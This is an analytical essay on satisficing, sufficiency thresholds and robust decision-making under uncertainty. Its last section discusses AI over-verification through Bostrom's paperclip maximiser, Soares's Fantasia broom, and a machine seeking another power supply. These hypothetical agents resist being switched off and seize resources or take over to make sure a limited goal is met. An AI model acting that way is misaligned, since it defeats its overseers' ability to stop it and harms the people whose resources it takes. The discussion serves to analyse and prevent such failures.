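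Uncertainty adds new versions of the problem. Under a chance constraint of 0.95, an agent may cut a stranger's chance of having enough from 100% to 95% for no reason. Under an expected-value threshold of 10, the agent may replace a certain 100 with any gamble that averages 10. A duty to maximise the probability of sufficiency forbids the first, but it still lets the agent reduce a certain 100 to a certain 10 when 10 is enough. Some defenders of satisficing now require people to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. This rules out Bradley's interference, since leaving a good outcome alone takes no effort. Critics have objected to that version too.

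Some of the appeal of satisficing may come from risks that the examples are supposed to exclude. Michael Slote, who defended satisficing in ethics and in rational choice, thought that a house seller could reasonably take the first good offer even if waiting a few days would cost and risk nothing. Schmidtz replied that this seems sensible only because turning down a good offer is risky in the real housing market. If offers of $200,000 and $210,000 arrive together, he sees no reason to take the lower one, since both are satisfactory.

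The probability of sufficiency fits Schmidtz's diagnosis well. If $200,000 is enough and waiting carries a 10% chance of ending up with less, the probability of sufficiency is 1 for accepting and 0.9 for waiting, however high the next offer might be. Without that risk, the probability is 1 for both, so the seller has no reason on this measure to prefer either.

### The drug case

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor who must choose among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first is sure to bring partial relief. One of the others would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Most people think she should give the first drug, although it is the only one that certainly isn't the best. So she should not simply maximise her chance of doing whatever will turn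 out best.

Utilitarians turn to expected utility to answer the complaint that their theory is impractical because nobody can know which act will have the best results. Feldman, discussing the same case, argues that this doesn't answer the complaint. Calculating expected utility is certainly difficult for the doctor, who needs a probability and a value for every possible result and in real cases may have neither.

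The case also raises a problem for a duty to do enough good. Now the only options are the safe drug, which gives partial relief worth 80, and one of the risky drugs, which is equally likely to cure the patient (worth 100) or kill them (worth −1,000). The threshold for enough good is 90.

| Drug | Outcome values | Expected value | Probability of at least 90 | Expected value, capped at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
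| Safe | 80 for certain | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Risky | 100 or −1,000, equally likely | −450 | 0.5 | −455 |

A doctor who maximises the probability of sufficiency gives the risky drug, for the same reason that a gambler chooses bold play, except that here the patient stands to lose. The actual-outcome reading also favours the risky drug. If the doctor's duty is to bring about a result of at least 90, she is certain to fail with the safe drug and has an even chance of succeeding with the risky one, so the more she wants to do her duty, the more reason she has to risk the patient's life.

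Neither drug meets an expected-value threshold of 90, so a sensible duty would require the one with the higher expected value, which is the safe drug at 80. A chance constraint accepts only the risky drug if the required probability p is 0.5 or less, and neither drug if p is higher. If the constraint then falls back on the highest available probability, it again selects the risky drug.

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would make the safe drug certain to suffice, and partial relief from a skin complaint is surely good enough when the alternative is a 50% chance of death. But a lower threshold also weakens the doctor's duty. If a completely safe cure became available, she would still be allowed to give only partial relief. She could avoid this by setting the threshold at whatever the best safe drug achieves, but then it would no longer reflect how much is enough for the patient.

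Lowering the threshold doesn't help when no option is certain to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 80. A mild treatment gives 80 with probability 0.90 and 70 otherwise. A harsh one gives 80 with probability 0.91 and kills the patient otherwise. A doctor who maximises the probability of sufficiency picks the harsh treatment, accepting a 9% chance of death to raise the chance of reaching 80 by one percentage point. The same problem arises at any threshold, however low, whenever one treatment is slightly more likely to reach it but much worse when it fails.

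Adding a second threshold, for disaster, handles both examples. The doctor might call any result of −500 or less a disaster and reject every treatment with more than a 1% chance of one. Of the rest, she would pick the treatment most likely to reach 80. This rule excludes the risky drug and the harsh treatment, so she chooses the safe drug and the mild treatment.

The limit on disaster has to be above zero, since hardly any operation is completely safe. Below the limit, however, a disaster again counts no more than a small shortfall. A treatment that succeeds 90.2% of the time and kills 0.5% of patients passes the 1% test, and it beats the mild treatment because 90.2% is more than 90%. The doctor could instead subtract a penalty:

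score = P(X ≥ T) − w × P(disaster).

The mild treatment scores 0.9 and this new one scores 0.902 − 0.005w, so the mild treatment scores higher if w is above 0.4. This score is an expected utility with three levels: 1 for enough, 0 for too little, and −w for disaster. Adding more levels would bring it closer to an ordinary scale of value.

Capped expected value already has such a scale. With a cap of 80, the mild treatment scores 79 and the harsh one −17.2, so the doctor needs no separate rule about disaster. But she must say how much worse death is than a persistent rash. If she can't or won't put a number on that, a strict limit on the chance of disaster is probably the better choice, even though it treats all risks below the limit alike.

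### Repeated acts

Expected values add. For any series of n acts,

E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ],

whether or not the outcomes depend on one another. If every act has an expected value of at least T, the series has an expected value of at least n × T. An agent who passes the test each time therefore passes it in total.

A series of acts can violate a chance constraint even if each act meets it. If each act independently has a 99% chance of sufficing, the chance that all n suffice is 0.99ⁿ.

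| Number of acts | Chance that all suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

An agent who never takes more than a 1% risk on any act will probably fail at least once in 100 acts if each carries that full risk and the risks are independent. If a single event with a 1% chance would spoil all 100 acts, there is a 99% chance that they all succeed. If the acts are like tickets in a raffle where exactly one of 100 is unlucky, one act is certain to fail, even though each has a 99% chance of succeeding.

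Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, turned this into an argument against moral absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Suppose an absolutist holds that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The absolutist doesn't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If he is, he isn't innocent and the absolutist may shoot. If he doesn't realise what he is doing, shooting him is forbidden.

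One answer is to refuse to shoot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. This would rule out almost all use of force, even in defence of others, because there is nearly always some chance. Another is to give the killing of an innocent person a very large negative value and compare expected values. That gives consistent advice over any number of cases, but it would justify killing someone known to be innocent if doing so saved enough lives, so the theory would no longer be absolutist. The remaining answer is to set a threshold and shoot only if the skier is sufficiently likely to be guilty.

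Suppose that the threshold is 95% and there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people. Each is guilty with probability 97%, independently of the other. The absolutist ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, which is below the threshold, so the absolutist ought not to shoot both. This conflicts with agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both.

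An absolutist can reply that the prohibition protects individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless there is strong evidence against him, and evidence about somebody on another slope is irrelevant to that claim. The pair of shootings therefore doesn't have to pass a separate test. Criminal courts work this way, since a jury considers the evidence against one defendant and not how many innocent people other juries have convicted. But violations then become almost inevitable in the long run. If the absolutist shoots 100 such skiers, about three will be innocent on average, and the chance that at least one is innocent is 95%.

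Others might give up agglomeration when the facts are uncertain. The raffle is a precedent, since it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it is not the unlucky one, though nobody should believe that no ticket is. Still, a person with a rifle has to decide about both skiers, and cannot follow advice to shoot each of them but not both.

A limit on the total risk would avoid the contradiction. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, includes a cumulative version among the refinements of filtered maximisation, a rule for absolutists. In the simplest form of a cumulative limit, an agent who wants at most a 5% chance of any violation over 100 acts can divide that 5% equally among them, allowing each act a risk of 0.05%. The total risk is then at most 5% however the acts are connected, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the separate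 chances.

Such a budget is hard to follow. It depends on how many risky acts a person expects to perform, and on whether a long drive counts as one act or ten. Someone who had used up the budget would have to refuse an act that is 99.99% safe, while a beginner could perform the same act. For duties owed to particular people, testing each act separately seems more reasonable to me than keeping a budget, although some violations will follow.

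### When the total is what counts

A failure in one round is less serious if a success in another can make up for it. In the first example, option B yields 10 with probability 0.6 and option C yields 100 with probability 0.15; otherwise, each yields 0. In a single round with a threshold of 10, B is four times as likely as C to yield enough. Suppose the choice is now repeated, with independent results, and the target is a total of 10 times the number of rounds.

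| Rounds | Target | Chance with B every time | Chance with C every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 15% |
| 2 | 20 | 36% | 28% |
| 3 | 30 | 22% | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.6% | 80% |
| 100 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 94% |

The order reverses at the third round. B never pays more than 10, so it must succeed every time to reach the target, and the chance of 100 successes in a row is less than one in 10²². C needs only ten successes in 100 rounds and gets fifteen on average. C's chance of reaching the target drops whenever the target passes a multiple of 100, because it then needs another success. For example, the chance falls from 80% with ten rounds to 51% with eleven before recovering.

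Over many independent rounds, the average result per round tends toward the expected value, which is 6 for B and 15 for C. The chance that the total is enough therefore approaches 1 if an option's expected value is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The case for an expected-value threshold is strongest here. A charity that funds hundreds of small, unrelated projects can reasonably accept long shots like C, but a family with one chance to pay the rent cannot.

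An agent who picks the option most likely to be enough in each round will pick B 100 times and almost certainly miss the total. To maximise the chance of reaching the total, the agent has to consider the whole series, and can then do better than choosing C every time. One plan is to choose C until choosing A, which pays 9 for certain, in every remaining round would bring the total to at least 1,000, and then switch to A. Two successes with C are enough if they come within the first eleven rounds. This plan succeeds about 98% of the time.

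The reversal depends on the rounds being independent and on being able to carry a surplus forward. If one event decides all 100 rounds, C again has a 15% chance of reaching the target and B a 60% chance. If each round is a day's food and nothing keeps overnight, the agent needs enough every day. Both options then have almost no chance of providing enough on all 100 days, though B's chance is higher.

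### Enough for many people

A choice that affects many people differs from repeated rounds of a game because one person's surplus doesn't automatically make up for another's shortfall. Suppose two villages each have 100 households, and each household has a 60% chance of having enough water. In one village, every household has its own well, and the wells fail independently. In the other, all the households depend on a single pipeline.

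| | Separate wells | One pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of households with enough | 60 | 60 |
| Chance that all have enough | practically 0 | 60% |
| Chance that at least half have enough | 98% | 60% |
| Chance that none has enough | practically 0 | 40% |

Each household has the same prospects in both villages. A planner who maximises the chance that everybody has enough prefers the pipeline, while one who maximises the chance that at least half do prefers the wells. A planner who maximises the expected number of households with enough is indifferent, because that number is the sum of each household's chance of having enough, whether or not their outcomes are linked.

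Requiring a high chance that everybody has enough becomes impractical in a large population. Even if each of 100 households with separate wells had a 99% chance of having enough, all of them would have enough only 37% of the time. For a city, the figure would be close to zero. A requirement about the share of people who have enough doesn't have this problem.

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) extend it to risky policies in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*. The rules they favour rank the wells and the pipeline equally. In their own example, Ann and Bob face two equally likely states of the world. Under one policy, both get 2 in the first state and nothing in the second. Under the other, Ann's results stay the same, but Bob gets nothing in the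 first state and 2 in the second. Bob has an even chance of 2 under either policy, so each person's prospects are the same under both.

A rival rule by the economist Marc Fleurbaey ranks the policy that links their fortunes higher. For each state, it finds the level that would be just as good if both people had it, then averages these levels across states. On a square-root scale, for example, a state where both have 2 counts as 2, while a state where one person has 2 and the other has nothing counts as (√2/2)² = 0.5. The linked policy averages 1 and the opposed policy 0.5, because the linked policy never leaves one person better off than the other.

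Adler and colleagues object to letting a choice depend on the fortunes of people whom it doesn't affect. They argue that learning Cleopatra had a miserable life should not change anyone's view of a policy today. But under Fleurbaey's rule, the best time for Bob's good luck depends on when Ann has hers, even though nothing changes for Ann. A defender of the rule can answer that inequality is a relation between people, so one has to look at both Ann and Bob. There may also be practical reasons to care about linked risks, since neighbours with working wells can share their water. But if they share, each household's chance of having enough is higher than 60%, and the two villages no longer offer the same prospects.

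The larger disagreement is about whether to judge people's prospects before the risk is resolved (*ex ante*) or their final outcomes (*ex post*). Suppose enough is 10 for each of 100 people. One policy gives everybody 9.5 for certain. Another gives each person 12 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Expected value per person | Total shortfall in expected values | Expected total shortfall in outcomes | Expected number with enough |
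|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 for certain | 9.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 12 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 10.8 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Judged by each person's expected value, the second policy gives everyone enough, although about ten people will end up with nothing. Adler and colleagues reject this approach because it ignores a severe shortfall when its probability is small. Their measures use final outcomes instead. The second policy does better on the expected number of people with enough, which is the sum of everyone's probability of sufficiency. The first does better on expected total shortfall, which in its simplest form ranks policies in the same order as the sum of everyone's capped expected value.

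These two measures also give different results for lotteries. Suppose ten people each need 10 units and there are only 90 to share. An equal split gives everyone 9, so nobody has enough. Drawing lots for nine full shares gives each person a 90% chance of enough and leaves one person with nothing. The expected number with enough is 0 with the equal split and 9 with the lottery, while the total shortfall is 10 either way. Adler and colleagues let the planner give extra weight to deep shortfalls, which breaks the tie in favour of the equal split. The better choice depends on whether a near miss is worth anything, as it did with the ferry ticket and the food for a trip.

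Sufficientarians often go further and give absolute priority to people below the threshold, so that no benefit to those above it can justify a loss to those below. This is meant to prevent many small benefits to the well-off from outweighing a serious harm to someone badly off. But suppose that 10 is enough and 9 is not, and that everyone can either have 10 for certain or face the same gamble, with a 1% chance of 9 and a 99% chance of 100. The gamble has an expected value of 99.09, yet absolute priority requires the certain 10, and would even if the chance of 9 were one in a billion. Adler and colleagues prove that no complete and consistent ranking of policies can combine this priority with the principle that, when everyone faces the same risk, a higher expected value for everyone is better.

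They describe their approach as treating any possible shortfall as critically important, whatever its probability. This is true when the alternative has no possible shortfall. But when both policies might leave people short, their formula multiplies each shortfall by its probability, so an unlikely shortfall counts for less than a likely one of the same size.

A planner who accepts absolute priority must also decide what to do with surpluses. The main version in the paper uses them only to break ties. If two policies have the same expected shortfall, the one with the larger expected surplus wins. This ranking can't be expressed as an expected utility. A poor person might have any of infinitely many levels between 9 and 10, and each level needs its own gap on the utility scale for differences among the rich, so that those differences never outweigh the slightest change for the poor person.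 A single numerical scale doesn't have room for so many separate gaps.

Ignoring surpluses restores expected utility and removes the sudden jumps, but it leaves the planner indifferent between giving everyone 10 and giving everyone 100. Using surpluses as a tie-breaker avoids that indifference when there is no risk. But real policies nearly always carry some risk of leaving somebody short, and their expected shortfalls will rarely be exactly equal, so the tie-breaker would seldom apply.

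## What can be required when the probabilities are unknown?

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate an option's expected value or its probability of sufficiency, so it can't apply the rules that use them. An insurer can estimate probabilities from long records of similar cases, but a government considering a carbon tax has no records of what such taxes do over a century. It can list several ways the century might go, without enough evidence to tell how likely each one is.

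Researchers who advise on decisions with unknown probabilities call this deep uncertainty. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) takes its definition from an encyclopedia of operations research. By this definition, people face deep uncertainty when they can list the plausible possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood, or when they know only that they don't know.

### Satisficing with and without probabilities

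Artinger and colleagues distinguish two research traditions that both go back to Simon's 1955 paper but have developed largely separately. The first studies satisficing under risk, where the agent knows the probabilities. In this setting, satisficing is typically inferior to optimising, because the agent has enough information to work out the best option, and an option that is merely good enough can at best equal it.

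Even under risk, the best method can involve an aspiration level, as it did for Simon's house seller. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the highest chance of hiring the best candidate. The best strategy is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them.

The second tradition studies problems in which nobody can work out the best option, because the possibilities are unknown or there are too many to compute. Researchers instead compare how well different rules perform. In a 2016 study of the online used-car market, Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all dealers start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Dealers wait less time before each cut in densely populated areas, where they can tell sooner from an unsold car that the price is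 too high. This suggests that they adapt the rule to their market, although another rule might earn more.

A car dealer can learn from hundreds of sales, but a government can't try out a climate policy for a century and then start again. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that methods for long-term policy have no track record, because their long-run results haven't happened yet. They therefore judge such methods mainly by whether the reasons for them are convincing.

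### Good enough in as many scenarios as possible

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that stays good enough across the widest range of possible circumstances. Suppose a town needs 10 units of water a day and must choose a supply that will last for decades. It considers five scenarios for the future climate.

| Policy | Very wet | Wet | Average | Dry | Very dry | Average supply | Worst case | Scenarios with enough |
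|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 9.6 | 3 | 4 |
| River pipeline | 40 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Desalination | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The pipeline has the best average because of its huge surplus in the very wet scenario. Desalination has the best worst case but never supplies quite enough. The reservoir supplies enough in four scenarios out of five, so a planner who uses robust satisficing builds the reservoir.

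The RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making, a method that applies this idea with computer models. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. Their model had too many possible combinations of settings to test them all, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 representative combinations. They then varied the five settings that mattered most and looked for policies that did reasonably well throughout. The tax and subsidy together could do better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by using it.

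The planner in the water example maximises in one sense, because they look for the policy that is good enough in the most scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this harmless, since many simple rules of thumb also amount to picking the option with the highest tally.

### Why not use a best guess?

The philosopher John Broome recommends that governments estimate the probabilities as well as they can and maximise expected value. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main argument for robustness is the objection that a policy chosen this way may be best on one estimate but disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

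Suppose a dam will supply 20 units if rainfall increases and nothing otherwise, while a group of small reservoirs will supply 12 units if rainfall increases and 9 otherwise. The best guess is that rainfall will increase with probability 0.7, but the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Policy | Expected supply at 0.7 | Expected supply at 0.3 | Share of the range where expected supply is at least 10 |
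|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 14 | 6 | 67% |
| Small reservoirs | 11.1 | 9.9 | 94% |

The dam is better under the best estimate of the probabilities. But a planner who applies robust satisficing to probabilities instead of scenarios builds the small reservoirs, because they meet the expected-value threshold over more of the range of possible probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad picture the admissible probability estimates as members of a committee. Maximising expected value on a best guess then lets one member decide for everyone. Choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value has a similar fault, because it uses only the most pessimistic member's estimate. Robust satisficing takes account of how many members find each option acceptable.

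### Why count "good enough" instead of "best"?

A planner could care about robustness without satisficing, for example by using Martin Starr's 1966 domain criterion, which selects the option that is best according to the largest share of the probability estimates. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate.

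Plurality voting can split the support for similar options. Suppose 60% of the committee prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If the committee is instead offered two versions of the combined policy, with different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most members who approve one version would presumably approve the other, so the two wouldn't split the vote. This matters for policy because analysts can divide any option into as many versions as they like.

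Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard of approval doesn't depend on which other options are available. Users of Robust Decision Making usually measure regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same scenario. In the water example, suppose a policy is good enough in a scenario if its regret is at most 2 units.

| Policy | Scenarios with low regret, pipeline available | Scenarios with low regret, pipeline unavailable |
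|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 2 | 4 |
| Desalination | 3 | 3 |
| River pipeline | 2 | |

The town chooses desalination if the pipeline is an option but chooses the reservoir if it isn't, even though it doesn't build the pipeline in either case. With a fixed threshold of 10 units, it chooses the reservoir in both cases.

Lempert and his colleagues defend the use of regret because decision makers don't want their choice to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason less weight than consistency, and add that regret is poorly suited to catastrophes. If global warming made the planet uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

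Like the P-model, a fixed threshold can rank a policy equal to one that is better in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing can be necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. The town can use another rule to reject any option that is worse than another in every scenario.

### Does counting scenarios bring probabilities back?

Counting each scenario once gives the same ranking as giving every scenario the same probability. In the water example, the reservoir's score of four out of five is its probability of sufficiency when each scenario has probability 0.2. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues acknowledged this equivalence for their own measure of robustness.

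The result depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities, as with the ghosts in Pac-Man. Suppose the town could also dig deep wells, which supply 10 units in the dry and very dry scenarios, but floods contaminate them in the other three. The reservoir beats the wells by four scenarios to two. If the planner now divides "very dry" into four scenarios, according to when the drought begins, the wells win by five to four.

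The reservoir supplies enough in both scenarios where the pipeline does, and in two others, so it is at least as likely to supply enough whatever the probabilities are. The reservoir and the wells can't be ranked this way, because each supplies enough in some scenario where the other doesn't. The wells are more likely to supply enough if the very dry scenario is more probable than the very wet, wet and average ones combined, so the planner has to judge whether it is.

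An argument from Leonard Savage raises a problem for counting probability estimates instead of scenarios. If a planner treats every probability from 0.3 to 0.9 as equally likely to be the right one, the planner's overall probability that rainfall will increase is their average, 0.6. Robust satisficing was meant for people who have no such single probability, but this planner has one and can use it to calculate expected values of 12 for the dam and 10.8 for the small reservoirs.

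Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the right response is to have a range of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. The share of the range that supports a policy is then different from the probability that the policy is right.

They are unsure how convincing this is. Advocates of Robust Decision Making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also fails for scenarios, since exactly one of them will happen. This problem seems more serious, because the method usually counts scenarios.

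They think robust satisficing deserves further study and that its defenders may be able to answer the objections, though only by changing parts of the usual account, such as the use of regret. In their view, the greatest obstacle is that approval voting may not be the best way to combine the committee's opinions. It compares well with plurality voting, but other voting methods also don't require members to name a single favourite, and they don't need a threshold of acceptability.

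### Measuring distance instead of counting

Operations researchers have found ways to compute robust plans without counting scenarios. Jaillet and colleagues describe methods that measure how large a range of circumstances a plan can tolerate. One measures how far conditions can move in any direction from a central case before the plan might fail. Another uses the volume of the largest region of a chosen shape in which the plan always works.

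The two measures can rank options differently. Suppose one water system works if rainfall is anywhere from 40% below today's level to 60% above it, and another works from 30% below to 100% above. The first tolerates a change of up to 40% in either direction, compared with 30% for the second, but the second works over a wider range (130 percentage points rather than 100). A town that expects drought should prefer the first, so the choice of measure again depends partly on which changes seem likely.

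*Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2022) starts from past data. A firm with a year of weekly records has at most 52 observations, and the plan that would have cost least in those weeks may have done well partly by luck. The usual remedy is robust optimisation, which picks the plan with the lowest worst-case expected cost across all probability distributions within a chosen distance r of the records. But managers rarely know what r should be.

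In robust satisficing, the manager instead names an acceptable expected cost, τ. For each plan, k is the smallest number such that, for every possible distribution P,

expected cost under P − τ ≤ k × distance of P from the records.

Long and colleagues call k the plan's fragility, and the manager picks the plan with the lowest k. The target may be missed if the future differs from the past, but a low k keeps the expected overrun small relative to that difference.

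Suppose plan 1 has an expected cost of 100 on past demand, plus 8 for each unit by which average demand rises. Plan 2 has an expected cost of 105, plus 3 for each unit. Average demand can rise by at most 10 units, and the size of the rise is used as the distance from past demand. If the target is 110, a rise of 10 puts plan 1 over the target by 70 and plan 2 by 25. The ratio of overrun to rise is highest at 10 units, so the plans' fragilities are 7 and 2.5, and the manager picks plan 2. If the target is 102, only plan 1 meets it on past demand, so the manager has to accept the more fragile plan.

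The inequality covers infinitely many distributions, but a computer can check it with one calculation per past record. For each record, it finds the largest value, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's cost minus k times its distance from the record. The plan satisfies the inequality if the average of these values is at most τ. For many common types of cost, the whole problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

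In one test on simulated data, Long and colleagues chose investments using 30 past observations and evaluated them on 10,000 new ones. The portfolio that was best on the past data was supposed to keep the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to 0.1, but it was 0.25 on the new data. Robust satisficing often produced a lower loss than robust optimisation for the same average return. With 300 observations and the same limit, the two methods performed similarly.

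In another test, a seller distributed stock among 20 shops using only five past observations of demand. Robust satisficing gave lower costs than robust optimisation, both on average and in unusually expensive cases. A small change in r could also alter the costs sharply, whereas they changed little when the target was slightly different. Long and colleagues do not rule out that robust optimisation does better on other problems.

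This method avoids the arbitrary division into scenarios, but the manager still has to choose how to measure distance, and the plan has to meet the target on past data. Relying on past data is reasonable for a shop whose future demand will probably resemble last year's, but a government planning for a climate that nobody has experienced has no comparable records.

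## Why can a limited goal still reward unlimited effort?

An agent that knows all the relevant probabilities can still rarely be certain that it has succeeded. A person who needs ten paperclips counts them once or twice and then stops. But an agent that maximises its probability of having ten paperclips gains a little from every further count, so if counting has no downside for it, it never has a reason to stop. Over-verification means spending ever more resources to become surer of having met a limited goal.

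### Paperclips and a cauldron

Some things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can use more resources to make more paperclips. Asking for exactly one million might therefore seem safer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the AI might still never stop. After making what looks like a million paperclips, it has to allow for a small chance that its memories are false or that it hallucinated making them. More sensors, computers and energy might reduce this chance, while stopping would leave it unchanged, so the AI's expected utility is higher if it keeps building.

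The size of the order makes little difference. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book, tells the story with ten paperclips. It calls the outcome "infrastructure profusion", Bostrom's term for an AI diverting most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense. Bostrom's AI takes resources because they help it check its paperclips, not because it wants to dominate anybody. The post also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that stories about AI taking over project an aggressive male psychology onto intelligence, although being smart is different from wanting to dominate. His point about motives doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on the AI having that desire.

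*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates the same problem with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps going after the cauldron is full. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that predicts the expected score of each action it considers and picks one that scores highly. The goal is limited because the broom gets credit for a full cauldron, not for each bucket. But if the broom calculates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches another pail.

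Soares finds two faults in Mickey's program. The score leaves out other things that Mickey cares about, and the program tries to maximize the expected score. The two are closely connected, because the omissions let the broom add pails without lowering the score. If water on the floor also lowered the score, the broom would stop once the loss from another pail exceeded the tiny gain in certainty. Soares quotes a more general warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

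The broom also has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off. An inactive broom can't refill a leaking cauldron, so being switched off lowers its chance of success, even when it has almost certainly succeeded already.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, as in the one-or-zero utility discussed earlier. If f(n) is the chance of failure after the agent has used n units of resources, its expected utility is

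1 − f(n).

If every extra unit lowers f(n), however slightly, the agent does best by using all the resources it can get.

A recount doesn't make success more likely by itself. It may reassure the agent or alarm it, but the paperclips are the same as before. It helps because an agent that finds some missing can make more. Suppose the chance that the agent is short of paperclips starts at 0.001, and each recount uses one unit and finds half of the shortfalls that earlier counts missed. If the agent corrects every shortfall it finds, then

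f(n) = 0.001 × (1/2)ⁿ.

The table gives the figures in millionths, with a cost of 0.00001 (ten millionths) per unit in the last column.

| Units used | Chance of failure | Gain from the last unit | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 490 |
| 2 | 250 | 250 | 240 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 115 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
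| 7 | 7.8 | 7.8 | −2.2 |

Without a penalty for using units, the agent would still benefit from using a seventh unit, or even a seven-hundredth. The penalty makes it stop after six and accept a 1 in 64,000 chance of failure.

How much a small penalty restrains the agent depends on how quickly extra checks stop helping. It is optimistic to assume that each check halves the chance of failure, because the first few checks usually catch the easy mistakes. Suppose instead that the chance of failure after n checks is 0.001/(n + 1), so that it falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original level.

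| Cost per unit | Units used if failure halves each time | Units used if failure is 0.001/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.000000001 | 19 | 999 |
| 0 | All available | All available |

These costs are fractions of the value of success. If success becomes a thousand times more valuable and the resources cost the same, their relative cost falls by a factor of a thousand and the agent uses more of them.

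How much an agent recounts also depends on which measure it maximises. An agent that maximises the probability of having a million paperclips treats one missing paperclip as total failure, while one that maximises capped expected value loses only a millionth of the full value. If the only uncertainty is a 0.001 chance that a single paperclip is missing, the second agent's expected loss is a billionth of the full value. It wouldn't recount even once if each recount used up 0.00001 of that value. If recounts used up nothing, it would keep recounting as long as the first agent does.

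Some doubts give the agent no reason to act, because no amount of resources would reduce them. If Bostrom's AI hallucinated its paperclips, for example, it might hallucinate the recounts too. Suppose that a tenth of the original 0.001 chance of failure comes from a fault that would mislead every check in the same way. Each recount still helps by bringing the chance of failure closer to 0.0001, though never below it, and building a completely different kind of instrument might help more. The argument requires only that the agent can always do something that helps a little, not that it can reach certainty.

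In a real program, rounding could make the gain disappear. Computers commonly store numbers in 64 bits, which is too few to distinguish probabilities extremely close to 1 from 1 itself. If the chance of failure halves with each unit, the stored probability of success becomes exactly 1 after about 45 units. This limit depends on how the program stores numbers, and a program that stored the chance of failure instead would continue much longer.

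### Conditions for extreme effort

The argument for unlimited effort requires four conditions:

- The agent maximises its chance of success. An agent that accepts any probability of at least 0.99 may stop at 0.999.
- Extra resources are free, or cost the agent less than they add.
- No deadline arrives before the extra resources can help.
- Drastic action to get the resources doesn't itself make failure more likely.

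An agent's score may not count the resources it uses, even when other people have to pay for them. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* remarked that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stops optimising. The owner would certainly want to cut the power, but the bill isn't part of the machine's score, and a machine that expects to lose its power has a reason to find another supply.

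Some people expect resources to cost a superintelligent agent very little. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what an AI would find costly without knowing what it wants. The paperclip AI has no costs because the story gives it no other desires, not because it is intelligent.

Even a weak competing desire can restrain an agent with a limited goal. Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent that is already 99.9% sure of it, and the agent dislikes harming people just enough to count taking over the world as a loss of 0.01. Taking over would gain it at most 0.001, by making success certain, so it doesn't take over. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could have the same dislike of harm and still take over, because the paperclips it could make afterwards would be worth far more than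 0.01.

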